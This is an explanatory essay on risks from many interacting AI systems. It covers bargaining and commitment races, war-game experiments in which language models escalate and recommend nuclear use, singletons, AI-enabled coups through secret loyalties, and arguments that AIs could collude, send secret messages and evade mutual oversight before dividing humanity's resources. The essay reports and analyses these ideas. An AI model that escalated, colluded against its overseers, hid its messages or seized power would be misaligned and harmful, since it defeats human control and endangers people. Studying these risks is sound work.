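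A deal can also fail because the sides can't commit to keeping it. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning is 60 percent now and will be 90 percent in five years. A offers B 40, which is more than the 30 (40 − 10) B could expect from fighting now. But in five years B could expect 0 (10 − 10) from a war, so A could then demand nearly everything. B may therefore prefer to fight now.

AI might help with both problems. An AI inspector could confirm that a weapon exists without revealing how it works, and an AI system might be able to prove that it will keep a promise. Cases where the two sides start with different beliefs or ideas of fairness are harder for Torges's opponents.

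### Threats and mismatched beliefs

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers what happens when developers give their systems different priors, the beliefs an agent holds before it sees any evidence. Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, assumes each system captures its developer's values perfectly, so no failure in the model comes from misalignment.

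In his example, one agent threatens another, and the target does not know whether the threat is a bluff. He uses symbols; the numbers here are invented. Suppose the target owns 100 units. The threatener demands 30 and says it will destroy 90 if the target refuses, though doing so would harm the threatener too. The target should give in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above one third, because a one-third chance of losing 90 is as bad as losing 30 for certain.

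Suppose the threatener believes the target puts this probability at 60 percent. It expects the target to give in, so it binds itself to carry out the threat. But the target actually puts the probability at 10 percent, so its expected loss from refusing is only 9 units. It refuses, and the threatener destroys the 90 units.

Neither agent has made a reasoning error. If both had known that the target's figure was 60 percent, the target would have paid, and if both had known that it was 10 percent, the threatener would not have bound itself. Either way, nobody would have carried out a threat.

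Experience may not correct such beliefs. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, points to cases in which several models of another agent fit the evidence equally well. A government that has never had to decide whether to launch its missiles may look the same whether it is bluffing or would really launch them. Two very capable AI systems could study its whole history and still disagree about which is true. If the systems are neural networks, their initial beliefs might even depend on the random numbers from which training started.

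### Two fair ways to divide the seabed

The other problem Clifton raises is equilibrium selection. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Bargaining games tend to have many equilibria, and two agents can do very badly if they follow different ones.

In an invented example, countries A and B each send an AI delegate to divide 90 units of seabed minerals. A's factories can use at most 45 units, while B can use all 90. If the delegates fail to agree, the countries fight and ruin the whole deposit.

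| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution | 45 | 45 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 30 | 60 |
| War | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions are standard in game theory and have sensible arguments behind them. The Nash solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two gains. An equal split gives 45 × 45 = 2,025, compared with 30 × 60 = 1,800 for the other split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. A could get at most 45 and B at most 90, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, which is 30 for A and 60 for B.

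A's developer has built a delegate that follows the Nash solution and refuses anything below 45 units. B's developer has built one that follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and refuses anything below 60. Together they demand 105 units, but only 90 are available, so they fight and both get nothing. A would have been better off accepting 30, and B would have been better off accepting 45.

Refusing 30 units and getting none can be rational, because a delegate known to settle for 30 may never be offered more. If A's developer expects nine out of ten counterparts to accept the Nash split and the tenth to fight over it, a delegate that holds out for 45 will get 40.5 on average. That is more than 30, so the developer's bet was reasonable even though it lost in this case. Torges adds that a system could also acquire such a habit by accident, by imitating people who reject unfair offers or through training that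 penalized giving in too easily.

Tests of either delegate on its own would not have revealed the danger, however long the tests ran, because each would have divided minerals peacefully with copies of itself. Clifton concludes that developers cannot judge whether a system is safe without considering which other systems it will meet.

If the developers had swapped rules, A's delegate would have accepted 30 and B's 45, leaving 15 units to bargain over. So a mismatch leads to war only if each rule favours the side that adopted it. But developers will tend to choose the rule that favours them if they can tell in advance which one does.

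Torges wants today's developers to settle on a rule rather than leave the choice to their successors, because he thinks today's developers mostly cannot tell who would gain from each rule. More far-sighted systems could work this out, and would then have to bargain over the rule and over how to choose one, creating "incompatibility problems all the way down". He accepts that advanced systems might reason together until they found a rule they could all accept, but he sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

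Some evidence suggests that separate upbringings lead to different ideas of fairness. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites a study in which Western students offered 42 to 48 percent on average, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. People also tend to cooperate less with members of other cultures, though this may be because they distrust strangers. For machines, he cites a 2021 experiment by Stastny and colleagues in which random differences at the start of training were enough to produce incompatible bargaining rules, even with the same training procedure.

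Once developers have agreed on compatible rules, they have little reason to cheat, because an incompatible system would hurt its own maker too. They could train their systems in shared environments, or test each new system against existing ones before release. Shah asked why developers who could coordinate this closely would not just build one system together. Clifton allows for that, but suggests that developers who could not agree on a joint system might still agree on a procedure for the most dangerous disputes.

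### Binding yourself before you think

Developers may have less time to agree than Torges would like, because an agent can gain by committing itself early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or die. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

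An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to another agent's commitment once it learns of it, so it does better to make its own commitment first. Thinking longer would lead to a wiser commitment, but in the meantime the agent might learn that another has already committed. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

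People seldom behave like this, but Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might, because an AI system could make an unbreakable commitment by changing its own code, and could convince others more easily than a person can that the commitment was real. Some systems might also be too strong to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet anyone else who would care about their reputation. He also points out that people do make brutal threats and get into costly fights, especially where there is no law.

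Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replied that only foolish agents would lose such a race. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split, and the first thinks $5 each is fair. If the second demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so committing early to a greedy demand gains them nothing.

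In the seabed example, A's delegate could accept B's demand for 60 units with probability just under three quarters, since 45 is three quarters of 60. B would get just under 45 on average and A about 22, which is much better than certain war. But they would still go to war about a quarter of the time. That risk might be tolerable in a dispute over minerals, but not if war could kill everyone.

Another participant objected that this method deters only agents that respond to incentives. An agent may have committed to a greedy demand long before it knew whom it would meet, because the bet looked good at the time. Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that anyone had a general solution even in theory.

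Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic in that discussion. He expected that most realistic agents would pick up some resistance to bullying from their history, as people do, and that this would make bullying unprofitable. He thought AI systems would probably handle such conflicts better than humans, but he kept the problem among his top priorities because so much was at stake.

A later reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued in April 2025 that artificial superintelligence would have no trouble with commitment races. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposed method could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating to disaster. Another proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which whoever made it could confirm or cancel it after seeing what others had done. The proposal's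 author admitted that this could start new races.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software has one advantage over human diplomats because it can sometimes let the other side inspect how it makes decisions. In the earlier example, two developers both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

Suppose each developer hands the choice to a program that can read the other program first. A's program is careful if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise it rushes. If B submits the same program, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program rushes, and B gets at most 1. So B has no reason to change, and neither does A. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. It works without a court or treaty, even if the developers interact only once.

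A program that is careful only when the other program is an exact copy is fragile, because one extra space in B's code would lead both to rush. A more flexible program could simulate the other and copy whatever it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld, who has also worked on cooperative AI, found a simple solution. In a small, randomly chosen fraction of cases, the program is careful without running a simulation, and in the rest it simulates the other program. The chain of simulations eventually ends with a careful choice, which every program in the chain copies.

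Reading each other's code helps the two sides most by showing whether a promise will be kept. B's fear that a stronger A will demand more in five years would disappear if B could see that A's system would never do so. Reading code also helps each side tell real threats from bluffs, because a threat written into the code is real.

Transparency does not settle which deal the parties should choose. Programs can enforce the equal split of the seabed just as well as the 30/60 split, so the two delegates could read each other's code, see that they were about to fight, and still fight if neither could change. If only one could change, it would have to give in. That makes being unable to change more attractive, so transparency may speed up a commitment race.

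In practice, each side must also be sure that the code it has read is the code that will run, which is hard to check in a rival's military data centre. Today's AI systems are also neural networks with billions of numerical parameters. Someone who had all the parameters could test the network in many situations, but could not tell from them what it would do in a crisis nobody had thought to test.

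Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have also studied safe Pareto improvements, which reduce the harm if bargaining fails but don't settle the dispute itself. The two delegates might bargain as before, but agree that if they reach a deadlock they will simulate the war and divide the minerals according to the result. Both sides would be better off than after a real war. The difficulty is ensuring that neither becomes more stubborn because failure is less frightening.

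### Flash wars, and whether an aligned system would warn of one

Critch included two short stories about war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In both, countries A and B build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking.

In version 1a, each country sets its system to respond to an attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In version 1b, people monitor the system's reports and are under public orders to retaliate if it detects an attack. The system gives them false information, they follow their orders, and everyone dies.

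More reliable detectors would make both stories less likely. But Critch argues that the malfunction is only part of the cause, because the same fault would do little harm between countries that were not ready to annihilate each other. He also thinks a slow war is less likely than a fast one to end in extinction, since peacemakers have more time to step in. A slow war could still end that way if each side reluctantly kept building more autonomous weapons until no one was left.

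Something goes wrong in both stories, so they do not show that well-aligned systems would go to war. In the discussion under the post, Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, argued that such systems would help to prevent war. Honest superintelligent advisers, he said, would tell leaders that a war would probably kill the leaders and everyone else. Only a few powers would need to agree on a way out, and those powers have avoided nuclear war so far.

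Clifton answered by describing a flash war in which the AI systems are mostly aligned. Leaders hand over most military decisions to their systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, tell the leaders about them, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. When something triggers the commitments, the leaders don't intervene, either because the war moves too fast or because they decide that their systems can fight it better than they can. Each side stays unsure how much the other is willing to suffer, and the systems fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has permanently collapsed.

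Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He thought an AI system powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of doing so. Bargaining problems might still lead to mutual destruction, but the AI's users should not be very surprised, because it would have given them well-calibrated warnings.

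Clifton was less sure. Leaders might see their systems outperform people in many fields and assume the systems were equally good at crisis bargaining, and competition might discourage anyone from checking. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. He thought that if leaders did know how competent their systems were, this might be because researchers had already worked hard on cooperation between AI systems and developed ways to test it.

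Shulman's reply is convincing about wars that nobody expects, but less so about wars that people knowingly risk. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, and he went ahead with the blockade. An AI adviser that gave him the same figure would have told him nothing new. In the seabed example, A's developer also knowingly accepts a one-in-ten chance of war. Shulman acknowledged that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not.

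### War games with language models

Researchers have started to observe how language models behave in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which eight AI agents played countries with different identities and histories. Over 14 simulated days, they chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. The researchers tried five language models and three starting situations, one of them neutral. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate.

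In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously. Occasionally the game replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and notified only that player, much like the malfunction in Critch's stories.

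No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other's signals credible. This counts against the hope that reliable signals will be enough to keep the peace.

Behaviour also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 percent of those with a deadline. One model seemed passive in the open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline, so anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it.

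The largest of these experiments, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests single decisions. It uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and varies the wording and the country that the model advises. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of those GLM answers recommended threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent, and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 percent.

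All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, although just the order of the options changed. This matters for Clifton's argument because a rival can hardly form accurate beliefs about a delegate whose answers change when the options are reordered. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. As Jensen and colleagues point out, that might be sound strategic reasoning, and their experiment cannot show whether it is.

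Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a fictional country that was competing with its neighbour for a resource. Only the country they advised had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English.

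Other games come closer to ordinary bargaining. Payne describes a 2025 tournament in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's adapted to their opponents. Torges worries about such differences between developers, though this kind of tournament does not test whether two models can agree on what is fair.

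It is hard to predict how any of these models would behave with real authority. The oranium experiment used a fictional game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. In that game and in Payne's, one side could win outright, and a model that plays to win may escalate where a model faithfully serving a real government would not. Jensen and colleagues made the models choose from a fixed list, which may have left out actions the models would have proposed on their own. Developers have since released stronger models. The experiments are better evidence that behaviour varies between models and situations than that any particular model would start a war.

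Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such control would rule out version 1a of Critch's story, but not version 1b, in which people make the final decision using an AI system's report of what is happening.

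## Whether one dominant system would be safer than many

Some writers think humanity would be safest if a single decision-making body took charge of the world, because wars and races require at least two competitors. Others think this would make humanity's future depend on one system or one ruler. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the number of AI systems matters much if none of them cares about people.

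### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom listed four problems that a singleton could solve but separate powers might never solve. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space, in which competitors would use up resources that everyone could have shared, according to a model by Hanson. It could stop one state or small group from using a technological lead to seize enormous wealth. It could also keep evolution from leading to a terrible outcome for civilisation.

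Separate actors would find evolution especially hard to resist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all digital minds spend everything they earn on copying themselves, and their numbers grow by 10 percent a year. The other half spend a little on art and friendship, and their numbers grow by 9 percent. After 500 years, the second group will make up only about 1 percent of the population. On their own, they can prevent this only by giving up art and friendship. Digital populations might also grow so quickly that this takes far less than 500 years. A singleton could tax copying, or pay minds to keep doing what people value.

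Bostrom also gave the main argument against singletons, which is that "all the eggs are in one basket." When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. A bad singleton would have no other states around it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce this risk by keeping many different societies within it. But a bad singleton probably wouldn't do this, even though its people would need the variety most.

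Trying to create a singleton could be dangerous too. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in such a race between the United States and China: the other side may win, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. War is more likely because nobody can count AI capabilities like missiles, so both sides might expect to win.

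Fearon doubts that winning the AI race would enable a country to rule the world. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find every enemy submarine or build a perfect missile defence, but Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could defeat such plans.

### Obedient AI in many hands

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, fears that a world with many owners of AGI would end in disaster even if every system did exactly what its owner ordered. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he argues roughly as follows:

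1. The first AGIs will take orders from their owners rather than serve humanity in general, because this is easier to build and because people who run AGI projects like power.
2. If takeoff is fairly slow, the first owners cannot easily stop others from building AGI. They would have to hack rival projects and then monitor everyone, which might fail or start a nuclear war.
3. AGI therefore spreads to more and more owners, and the systems become able to improve themselves.
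4. Sooner or later, one owner tells a system to hide, build robot factories, make itself more intelligent and take over.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins, so even owners who would prefer peace have a reason to attack.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that players face only once, with more players joining all the time. A single bad decision is enough for disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each owner independently had a 1 percent chance of ordering an attack each year, the chance of an attack within a year would be about 5 percent with five owners and 63 percent with a hundred. With five owners, it would reach about 40 percent within ten years. This fits Herd's view that a handful of governments might survive for a while, but not indefinitely. He points out that only nine countries have taken part in the nuclear standoff so far.

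Better computer security does not reassure him, because an attacker could stay out of reach, building factories underground or even far from Earth, until it had a working weapon.

Herd cites Eli Tyre, who says an argument like this must assume that in some form of conflict, attack beats defence or the more intelligent side has a large advantage, and that the weapons are cheap to build or easy to hide. Tyre considers this likely because attackers can choose the form of conflict that suits them. For example, people might secure every computer and still have no defence against an engineered disease.

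The attacker would also have to outgrow everyone else. It would start with a few hidden machines, while the other owners had whole economies and AI systems of their own looking for it. Herd assumes that self-improvement would more than make up for this disadvantage, but Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a leader would probably not improve fast enough to leave its rivals behind. He expects each gain in intelligence to bring smaller benefits, and physical limits to slow the growth of hardware. He also expects weaker systems to form coalitions against any system that tried to dominate.

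After two days of discussion under his post, Herd concluded that the danger was obvious enough for the first owners of AGI to try to stop all the others, even at considerable risk. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little violence as possible and share the benefits broadly. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to build a superintelligence that serves humanity as a whole, and hand power over to it. This plan leads to a singleton and relies on a few very powerful people giving up their power.

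### Keeping order without a ruler

People who fear a world of many systems often compare it with a single system that works well. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised technology, lists what could go wrong with a single system:

- It could permanently fix values that much of humanity rejects.
- It could stagnate, as large institutions often do.
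- People would compete fiercely to control it, and the most ruthless might win.
- Fewer independent people would test it, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to fool them.
- Nuclear powers that expected a rival to build it might attack first.

The essay does not claim that these risks are worse than those of many systems, which include widespread access to dangerous weapons and constant attempts at takeover. It also notes that concentrated power has often led to totalitarianism. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, relies on similar history in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to concentrate control of AI. Past dictatorships all had neighbours, so they are an imperfect guide to a world government, but they give little reason to think it would behave better.

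Supporters of a world with many AI systems still have to explain what would keep it peaceful. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report that advanced AI need not consist of all-purpose agents. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do one task with limited time and resources. One might design a drug, another test it, and another write software for new services. Since making a new service is itself a task, he argued, the collection could eventually do everything a superintelligence could, including AI research, without any single agent trying to run the world.

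Companies have since found that customers like general agents, which can finish a whole project without a person joining the pieces. This weakens Drexler's picture more as a forecast than as advice, because a general system can still work on a limited task with limited permissions. Services also would not prevent the disaster that Herd fears, since an owner could use them to plan an attack.

Hanson relies on law rather than shared values to keep humans safe. In a 2009 blog post, he argued that people who had to move to another country would care more about whether its inhabitants kept the peace than whether they had similar values. He thinks the same is true of living alongside machines. AI systems that own things and trade with one another will need secure property rights, so they may hesitate to rob humans, since that would make all property less secure. Retired people are a reassuring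 comparison because they do little paid work and own a great deal, yet younger people do not kill them for their savings. However, younger people have a reason to protect the old that machines would lack, since they expect to be old themselves.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make attacks harder. In 2023 he proposed speeding up the development of technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others, such as air filters and ultraviolet light against engineered germs. He compared the result to Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent and decentralised. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. It gives each component only the access it needs, and a mathematical proof shows that it keeps the components isolated from one another.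 Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

The main difficulty for this plan is Tyre's point that attackers choose the form of conflict, since defenders then have to protect everything. In addition to defence, Buterin suggested in 2025 that the world prepare a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. This would require the kind of global coordination that a singleton is supposed to provide.

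### When a few people control the system

If the singleton is an obedient AI, the people who give it orders rule the world. In April 2025, Davidson, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which later versions might inherit, and the systems could then spread through the army and the government before anyone noticed. Or the leaders of an AI project could keep its best systems to themselves and use millions of copies to plan strategy, develop weapons and hack their opponents.

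All three methods bypass the soldiers and officials who, as Kulveit and colleagues noted, can refuse to carry out an order. *Liberty by Design* points out that full automation also removes whistleblowers, who can tell the public about abuses even when everyone else obeys.

Davidson and his colleagues suggest that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several parts of government access to the most powerful ones. These measures would be easier to put in place before anyone has a decisive lead.

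Their work is a serious problem for Herd's plan. In the early stages, a group that stops all other AGI projects to save humanity would act much like a group that wants to rule it. Both would work in secret, sabotage their rivals and monitor everyone else, and the first group might turn into the second. A supporter of a singleton could reply that countries should create one by treaty in advance, with courts and elections to restrain it. Bostrom thought that a singleton created before anyone had a decisive lead might share the benefits more fairly.

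The risk of coups also weakens the case for many systems. Having several AI powers would not prevent coups within them, and the result might be a stable balance among dictators.

### Whether superintelligences would leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares think that several misaligned superintelligences would be about as deadly as one. The disaster story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has only one, called Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say that one system will probably pull ahead of the rest. They also thought that including several AI factions would have made the story longer without changing how it ended.

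Their argument, mostly from *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, has these steps:

1. Several superintelligences with different goals would all lose by fighting, so they would look for a deal.
2. They would have ways to make reliable deals that people do not have. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a new AI to pursue a mixture of their goals.
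3. People could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design for a joint AI from one that would cheat them.
4. People would also have little to offer and no serious threat to make.
5. Each AI would therefore get more from a deal that divided humanity's resources than from one that respected humanity's property.

The fifth step is a reply to Hanson's hope that robbing humans would make all property less secure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when a farmer takes eggs from his own hens, his neighbours do not conclude that he is a thief. Similarly, AI systems could have strict laws against stealing from each other and none against stealing from people. They also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge and give them most of the property. Nobody could say when or how the human residents would take over, but few people would expect the mice to stay in power.

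Some researchers hope to control AI systems by setting them against each other, for example by rewarding each one for reporting the others. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by offering treasure to informers, which works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure. If the AI systems were helping people build an aligned superintelligence, they would know that they would lose their chance to take control once it was finished, and would try especially hard to collude just before then.

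Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk, thinks the same conclusion follows from less exotic assumptions. In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, he begins with a more exotic version, in which superintelligences cooperate without communicating. Because there are far fewer ways to reason very well than to reason badly, they would come to think alike, and each could predict what the others would decide. He compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate rooms. A third suspect who did not know them would tell a different story, and the police would catch him, though nobody meant him harm.

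But Ruthenis thinks the conspiracy requires only that powerful parties can communicate with each other better than with weak ones. He imagines two colonial powers that hate each other and a tribe whose land they both want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power lead the other into a trap. The offer is good, but the powers meet many times before either meets the tribe again. They drop hints about the offer at those meetings to gain small advantages, until both know about it. The other power then makes a counter-offer that the tribe cannot match, and the two divide the land.

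This is plausible, but colonial history is more mixed. The Iroquois played the French and the British off against each other for about sixty years in the eighteenth century. They lost much of their bargaining power when Britain defeated France, which left them only one empire to deal with. Rivalry between stronger powers gave them time, though not lasting safety, and time might be valuable to people still trying to solve alignment.

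One objection to the collusion argument is that AI systems might distrust each other. They would belong to rival companies, which would have good reason to keep them from reading each other's code and would watch them for disloyalty. A system invited to join a plot could not rule out that the invitation was a test. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that models trained separately can already send each other secret messages, and that more capable systems will be better at it. The objection seems strongest for systems around human level, which might want to conspire but be unable to, and weakest for superintelligences.

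Another objection is that some of the systems might be aligned. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a world with one superintelligence is about as likely to be safe as that superintelligence is to be aligned, while a world with many might be safe if enough of them are aligned. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. If three aligned systems are enough to protect humanity, the chance of survival is about 62 percent, roughly twice the chance with one system. If six are needed, it is only about 5 percent. But if all ten developers use the same training methods, the systems may be either all aligned or all misaligned, in which case the chance is 30 percent whether three or six are needed.

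Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the outcome would differ if one of the systems already cared about people, but they do not expect this. A reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggested that people might also tip the balance between two evenly matched superintelligences, even if they were too weak to defeat either. Small states sometimes have influence in alliances for this reason.

People might also have something to trade with AI systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they gain more by trading with people than by attacking them. One sceptical reader expected that within perhaps 10 to 30 years machines would do everything better and more cheaply, and people would then face the fall in wages that Bostrom described. The same reader noted that expansion into space might help,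 because land is scarce only on Earth. The proposal is therefore more convincing for the first years of advanced AI than for the distant future.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

If a singleton is too dangerous and unrestrained competition is too, rivals might try to keep each other in check. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to explain how it works. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the up-front cost of trying. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

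V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 1,000, I is 10 and π is one half, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. If π falls to one tenth, it has to be worth more than 9,100. So countries are less tempted to strike first when retaliation is more destructive or more certain.

The paper argues that a race to AGI has no such deterrent. It assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate, and that a misaligned AI would ruin both countries, whichever built it. A country that expects its rival to build AGI anyway can't escape that ruin by holding back, so the risk of ruin does little to deter it.

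*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that the brake could be Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They might begin with spying and covert hacking that spoils a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

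In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney named seven things that made nuclear deterrence effective and argued that AI lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to this and other criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

| What helped nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line that nobody may cross | Progress is gradual, so no step clearly calls for an attack | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and some vagueness can help |
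| Attacks are easy to see coming | States could hide their projects or spread them out | The largest data centres are hard to hide, and laboratories are easy to spy on |
| It is clear who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it |
| Weapons survive a first strike | Uncertain | Sabotage comes before an attack, so there is no need to retaliate |
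| Retaliation almost certainly works | States could rebuild data centres or protect them | Protection takes time and slows a project down |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape its owner's control | This gives even allies a reason to stop a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the situation | They do not yet | Security officials will come to understand it |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM is not really a form of retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, though the comparison is less reassuring if the target is a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if the United States knew that, it could ignore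 their threats.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a threatened state has little reason to stop its project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

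Whether deterrence works could depend on how quickly superintelligence arrives. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research might lead to it within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states can observe each other's progress well enough to deter each other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. That is true, but a state that has prepared and threatened sabotage may be more likely to act on a false alarm.

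MAIM would probably not last indefinitely even if it worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect deterrence to slow AI development rather than stop it. They also warn that if projects became secure against hacking, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. And if advanced AI no longer needed enormous data centres, there would be too many projects to watch, and the world would be more like the one Herd fears. Hendrycks and Khoja present the scheme as a way to gain some years for states to agree on inspections.

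Other proposals would make the leader less frightening or the follower less vulnerable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who might otherwise start a war to stop it from getting powerful AI first. The United States could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it.

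This last idea conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to sabotage. If a government protected its data centres well enough to survive an attack, a rival that believed in MAIM would see this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

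## Whether competition forces people to hand over control

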